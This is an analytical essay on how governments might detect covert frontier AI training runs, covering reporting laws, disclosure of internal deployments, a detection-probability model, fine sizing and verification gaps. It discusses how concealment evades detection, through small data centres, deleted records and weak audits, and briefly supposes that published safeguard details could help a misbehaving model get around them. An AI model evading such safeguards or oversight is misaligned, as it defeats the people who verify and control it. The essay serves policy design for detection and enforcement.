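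According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. If the developer plans no release, there is no date to count the 30 days back from.

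Developers may also ask officials whether a model still "under development" qualifies. The America First Policy Institute says it is unclear whether this would give the government any access at that stage. The order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The institute describes another case in which a federal rule did not cover an unreleased model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order reportedly named only those two. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month, and that the order did not cover it.

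The institute suggests that the government could extend the voluntary framework to internal models, require companies to give it access to those models, or have companies report regularly on their best models, perhaps every month. Each measure would apply once a model matched or beat the company's best existing model on the government's classified tests, whether or not the company meant to release it. This would solve the problem of timing, but only the company would know that it had such a model, so a dishonest company could still conceal it.

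### What developers could disclose, and what it would cost them

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill in what the laws leave vague. Their list of questions covers what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and who controls them. They would start with four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
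- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would answer every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a short version of the answers, and regulators or trusted reviewers would get a fuller one.

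None of the questions asks for a list of training runs. The most useful question for finding a covert run may be one outside the top four, about how the company divides its internal computing between these models and others. This question covers only the running of finished models, but inspectors could compare the answer with the company's records.

Disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run long before the product appears. If a company revealed that it was moving a lot of compute to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Details of its safeguards could help a thief, or a misbehaving model, get around them. A company that must publish unflattering findings may also choose to investigate less thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues think most of these problems can be managed with summaries and confidential channels.

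They expect most of the administrative cost to come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. An auditor could check that inventory against records of what the company's chips did.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose the deception. That may be true of a company with lawful models and a reputation to protect, but a company with an illegal model would incriminate itself by reporting honestly. Outside reviewers can help, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But a company that invites reviewers can choose which models to show them.

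### Why require reports from a company that will lie?

A duty to report training runs can help catch a company that hides one, even though the company won't report it and more detailed forms won't change that.

As the magic-pipe cases show, the duty to keep an oil record book doesn't stop a dishonest engineer from lying, but it gives American prosecutors an offence they can prove.

A duty to list all large training runs every quarter would do something similar. A quarter lasts at most 92 days, so at least one report would fall due during a 100-day run. To hide the run, the company would have to miss the deadline or have someone prepare a false report while the run was still going on. Either would be an offence even if no one had the power to inspect, though somebody would still have to discover it. The closest existing duty is the EU's, which requires notice at 10^25 operations. In New York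 and Illinois, a large developer commits an offence if it fails to identify itself, but not if it leaves out a run.

The penalty also has to matter to a company with nothing to sell. Kwon and Casper suggest fines proportional to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company's internal models comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent those models. A company with no revenue and no products could ignore the first two, but its executives would still have reason to fear personal liability.

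A reporting duty also gives employees and suppliers a specific breach to report. "My company never declared this run" is a much simpler complaint than "my company is doing something dangerous", and it's more likely to bring legal protection. Such reports need no audit either, but they work best if staff can read the declaration, as Baker and colleagues propose. In all three states, the summaries on internal use are exempt from public records laws, so an engineer may never see them. Suppliers could also help, since a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but none of these four laws requires providers to tell the regulator.

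The breach also has to be easy to recognise. Kwon and Casper compare rules based on what a model does for the company with rules based on a measurable quantity, such as the total compute spent on running it. Rules based on what the model does fit the risk better but rely on the company's own description. Rules based on a measurable quantity may cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but outsiders could check the quantity, so this kind of rule seems better for catching a company that lies.

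Finally, declarations give inspectors something to compare with chip and power records. This comparison is the basis of compute accounting, and it requires audits or inspection powers because somebody has to see both sets of information. California and New York provide for neither audits nor inspection powers. Their attorneys general can sue and obtain documents through the courts, but they need grounds for suspicion first. The EU's AI Office can ask for a model's technical file and compare the stated compute and energy use with other evidence. That could expose a false statement about a known model, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared one, because the office would have no file to request.

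Illinois's auditors might get further, because they will be inside the company. An auditor could ask for a record of the year's largest computing jobs and check that each one matched a model the company had assessed. This check would reveal an undeclared run unless the company had also falsified the record. The act doesn't settle whether such records are "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

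## Estimating the chance of detection with and without a product

Researchers have no set of known covert training runs from which to calculate how often audits, informants or satellite images expose one. A simple formula can't supply those rates, but it can show under what conditions the absence of a product would greatly change the chance of detection.

### The formula

An exposure channel is a way for evidence of a hidden violation to reach someone who can act on it. Employees are one channel and compute audits are another. The product channel exists when outsiders can obtain and test what the company made.

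Each channel has a detection rate, or hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time of exposing a violation that is still hidden. A rate of 0.25 a year means roughly a 2% chance each month. Over a full year the chance is about 22% rather than 25%, because each month's 2% applies only to violations that are still hidden.

If the rates stay constant, the chance that at least one channel exposes the violation is:

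*chance of discovery = 1 − exp(−Σ rᵢtᵢ)*

- *rᵢ* is the detection rate of channel *i*, per year.
- *tᵢ* is the number of years for which that channel is open.
- *Σ* means that one multiplies the rate by the time for each channel and adds up the results.
- *exp(−x)* is the number 2.718 raised to the power −*x*. Here it gives the chance that the violation stays hidden, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of discovery.

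The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that if one misses a violation, the others are no more likely to miss it. Under that assumption, two channels that each have an 80% chance of missing a violation have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of both missing it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company spends one year training a forbidden model, then either sells it or keeps it. All the detection rates here are invented. The product channel has a rate of 0.15 a year, starting when the model goes on sale. The other channels have a combined rate of 0.25 a year if they are strong and 0.05 if they are weak, starting when training begins.

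With strong channels and a sale, the sum over five years is 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.85, which gives an 84% chance of discovery. The other results are:

| Chance of discovery | Other channels strong | Other channels weak |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first year, sale or no sale | 22% | 5% |
| Within five years, if the model goes on sale | 84% | 57% |
| Within five years, if it never does | 71% | 22% |

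A rate of 0.15 a year implies an average wait of nearly seven years, close to the six or so years that Volkswagen's cars were on sale before the violation was exposed. But a single detected violation can't justify a rate that also has to cover violations that might never be detected.

The first-year figures are the same with or without a sale because a product can't expose the training run that creates it. Most runs also last less than a year. Strong channels would have less than a 7% chance of exposing a 100-day run before it finished, and weak ones less than 1.5%. An even chance of catching it in time would require a detection rate of about 2.5 a year, ten times the rate for strong channels. So anyone who wants to stop a run, and not just punish it, needs much better inspections whether or not the company intends to sell anything.

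Over five years, the lack of a product matters most when the other detection channels are weak. If those channels were strong, 29 of 100 covert runs whose models are never sold would still be hidden after five years, and sales would have exposed 13 of those. If the channels were weak, 78 would still be hidden, and sales would have exposed 35 of them.

### How large the fine would have to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a potential offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with its expected penalty. In the simplest case:

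*expected penalty = chance of discovery × size of the fine*

Suppose a company expects to gain $1 billion from a covert run, cares only about its average profit and will certainly pay the fine if anyone discovers the run. If the channels are weak and the company sells the model, the chance of discovery over five years is 57%, so a fine of about $1.75 billion would cancel the expected profit. If it never sells the model, the chance falls to 22% and the fine has to be about $4.5 billion, or 2.6 times as much. With strong channels, not selling the model raises the necessary fine only from about $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion.

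Becker pointed out that raising fines costs society less than catching more offenders, which requires paying more inspectors. But a company can't pay more than it has. A $4.5 billion fine on a company that has raised $3 billion, as Safe Superintelligence had, would deter it no more than a $3 billion fine. Existing fines can also be far too small. The EU's maximum for a company with no turnover is €15 million, so with a 22% chance of discovery the expected penalty would be about €3.3 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

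Raising the fine could also make violations harder to find. In the weak case, selling the model raises the chance of discovery by 35 percentage points. With a fine of $2 billion, selling adds about $700 million to the expected penalty, so a company that has already trained the model will sell it only if it expects to earn more than that. With a fine of $4.5 billion, it would need to expect more than about $1.6 billion. A heavier fine should deter some companies from training the model, but it gives the rest a stronger reason not to sell it.

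### How reassuring it is to hear nothing

The chance of discovery also determines how much an inspector can learn from the fact that no forbidden run has been found. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a company began such a run five years ago, and nobody has found one since. Of 1,000 such companies, 100 would be guilty and 900 innocent.

If the other channels are weak but guilty companies sell their models, 43 of the 100 would still be undiscovered after five years, and the chance that this company is guilty falls from 10% to 43 in 943, or about 4.5%. If guilty companies keep their models, 78 would still be undiscovered, and the chance falls only to 78 in 978, or about 8%.

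If the channels are strong, the suspicion would fall to 1.7% with a sale and 3.1% without one. Finding nothing can therefore somewhat reassure an inspector who has good access to a company's records, even if the company sells nothing, but not an inspector who relies on rumours and press reports.

### Published estimates for a hidden Chinese project

The closest published estimates concern governments. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

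A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. Here, hiding compute means acquiring it without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, assuming both countries act competently.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Even 200,000 could match the chip-hours of Grok 4's training in under two months, although Grok 4 would be far behind the frontier by then.

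The AI Futures Project does not expect such a project to make much progress. In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total. In an online discussion of the scenario, one of the team wrote that inspectors would very likely detect a project of that size, but that the team was more confident that it would progress slowly. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is a useful summary but not an independent check. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly argued that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the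 open ones.

Other estimates give reason to doubt that 1.4% is a safe upper limit. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Neither figure directly contradicts the scenario, because many of those chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work in scattered places, and the scenario assumes stricter enforcement than exists today. But the scenario depends heavily on that stricter enforcement.

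Readers have criticised the estimates from both directions. One asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to finish what the leading companies had been about a year from achieving. The reply was that it would have a tiny fraction of their compute. Another objected, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, in which case counting chips would not help much. The scenario includes measures to slow such research, but acknowledges that ideas are hard to contain. A third reader thought the danger was exaggerated and put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, without giving a period or a calculation. If the period were five years, a 70% chance would correspond to a detection rate of about 0.24 a year, close to the strong rate in the invented example.

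All these estimates are about states and don't apply to companies. A government can order its police, customs officers and electricity suppliers to help hide a project, but a company can't, and its own government can search its premises. However, a state in this scenario has to divert chips before it can hide them, whereas a large AI company already has plenty. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had lawful access to nearly 8% of the world's AI compute, more than five times the top of the range for China.

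*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later paper by two of the scenario's co-authors, deals with companies. It proposes that each AI company keep a database of every job its chips perform, with the chip-hours used, and publish a summary of how it divides its compute. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. With additional checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them.

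That would be much better than current practice and would reliably expose a company that devoted a quarter of its chips to a secret model. But if the error is a share of the company's compute, a company of OpenAI's size could still hide a training run like Grok 4's within a 6% error.

### When several channels fail together

The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the formula. A company that carefully hides its electricity use will also be careful about what its staff know and what its records show.

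Suppose the other channels have an average rate of 0.25 a year, as in the strong case, but half of the violating companies are careless and face a rate of 0.45, while the rest are careful and face 0.05. If nobody sells a model, the chance of discovery over five years is 89% for the careless companies and 22% for the careful ones. The average is 56%, well below the 71% in the original example. If everybody sells, the average is 76%. Not selling therefore lowers the average chance of discovery by 20 percentage points instead of 13, because the careful companies are the ones that only a product would have exposed.

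The size of a site can have the same effect. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also become less useful at about that size, and a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

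Koopmanschap and Barten are right that combining independent methods improves the odds of detection. But satellite images, electricity records and informants are only partly independent if a company can weaken all of them by choosing smaller sites. An audit of chip sales would be a better addition, because spreading chips across more buildings does not change how many the company bought.

Evidence from one channel can also prompt disclosures through another. At Volkswagen, an employee told US regulators the truth only after road tests had put the company under pressure. If that is typical, then when a company sells nothing, investigators lose the product channel and also some of the disclosures that product tests would have prompted. The 71% and 22% in the example would then be too high, because they were calculated as if the other channels worked equally well without a product.

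### Detection rates that change

Detection rates are unlikely to stay constant for five years. If they change, one can divide the period into shorter stages, multiply each stage's rate by its length and add the results.

Physical traces are strongest while the run is in progress. Afterwards, the company can return the chips to lawful work, and the people who worked on the run may move to other projects. Suppose the other channels have a detection rate of 0.25 per year during the year of training and 0.05 per year for the next four years. The chance of discovery over the five years is then 36% without a sale and 65% with one. This gap of 29 percentage points is more than twice the gap when the channels stay strong throughout. A product matters more in this case because it creates new evidence while the physical traces are fading.

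The rate could also rise. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing were not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training would therefore have to rely on shutting down data centres, and on inspectors and satellites. Suppose such tools arrive after two years and raise the rate from 0.05 to 0.5. Even if the company never sells its model, the chance of discovery over five years is then 80%, compared with 22% if the tools never arrive.

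Later improvements in detection can help expose an old training run only if evidence of the run still exists. A company that expects better inspections has a strong reason to delete its records first, so a rule requiring it to keep them could be valuable long before anyone can check them properly.

### False alarms

The formula leaves out false alarms, but inspectors will also suspect innocent companies. Suppose they screen 500 large data centres, one of which is hosting a forbidden run. Their method flags a site with a forbidden run 90% of the time and a site without one 5% of the time. They should expect about 25 false alarms, so a flagged site has only about a 3.5% chance of hosting the run.

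Such a method is still useful if inspectors can visit every flagged site, because it cuts the candidates from 500 to about 26. If they can visit only five, they will probably miss the training run. The detection rate therefore depends as much on the right to follow up suspicions as on the quality of the first warning.

A dispute about inspections helped to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the two sides differed mainly over the number of inspections. The United States was asking for seven a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests.

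Inspectors who wait for certainty will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. The AI Futures Project's range is for the amount of compute China could hide without giving unambiguous evidence, so it depends on how much certainty is required. The United States might have strong but disputable evidence of a much smaller project.

In the scenario *AI 2040*, either country can destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down, but would lose its own. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that this threat would be less credible than nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project would probably be the opinion of experts who disagree with one another. The essay also criticises the scenario for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. One of the scenario's authors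 replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

A company accused by its own government at least has courts to settle the matter, but they take time.

### Discovery that comes too late

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should happen next. Detection helps prevent harm only if it leaves enough time to act.

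Suppose a secret model will cause serious harm two years after its training begins, and the authorities need six months to confirm a report and intervene. To prevent the harm, a discovery must come within the first 18 months. With strong channels, the chance of discovery by then is 31% if the model is never sold and 36% if it goes on sale after a year. With weak channels, the chances are 7% and 14%. If the authorities need a year to act, the sale makes no difference, because any evidence it produced would come too late. The lack of a product is therefore a bigger problem for punishing a violation years later than for preventing harm soon after training.

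Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is an example of slow action after a discovery. It made sarin, a nerve agent, for its own use and never sold any. In June 1994, its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man. In July, people living near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of strange fumes. Police scientists tested soil from the area that autumn and found chemicals that sarin breaks down into. On 1 January 1995, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the discovery on its front page.

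The police still did not raid the compound. They were wary of appearing to persecute a religion, several regional forces had parts of the case, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until that April. On 20 March, Aum members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The police raided the compound two days later.

Aum had no product, yet evidence from its neighbours and the soil exposed it within months, so the case counts as a successful detection under the formula. But the authorities had physical evidence at least 11 weeks before the attack and did not use it in time.

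The early discovery probably saved lives. After the newspaper report, Aum destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the building used to make it. The sarin it released in the subway was a small, impure batch its chemists had made in a hurry. Aum also learned from the report that the police were getting close, and it attacked partly to disrupt the raid it expected.

An AI company that learned of an investigation could react faster than Aum did. The police could find and dismantle a chemical plant, but a finished model can fit on a portable hard drive, and inspectors who seize one copy can't be sure it was the only one. It is therefore especially valuable to discover a training run before it ends, because the chips can still be switched off before there is a finished model to copy.
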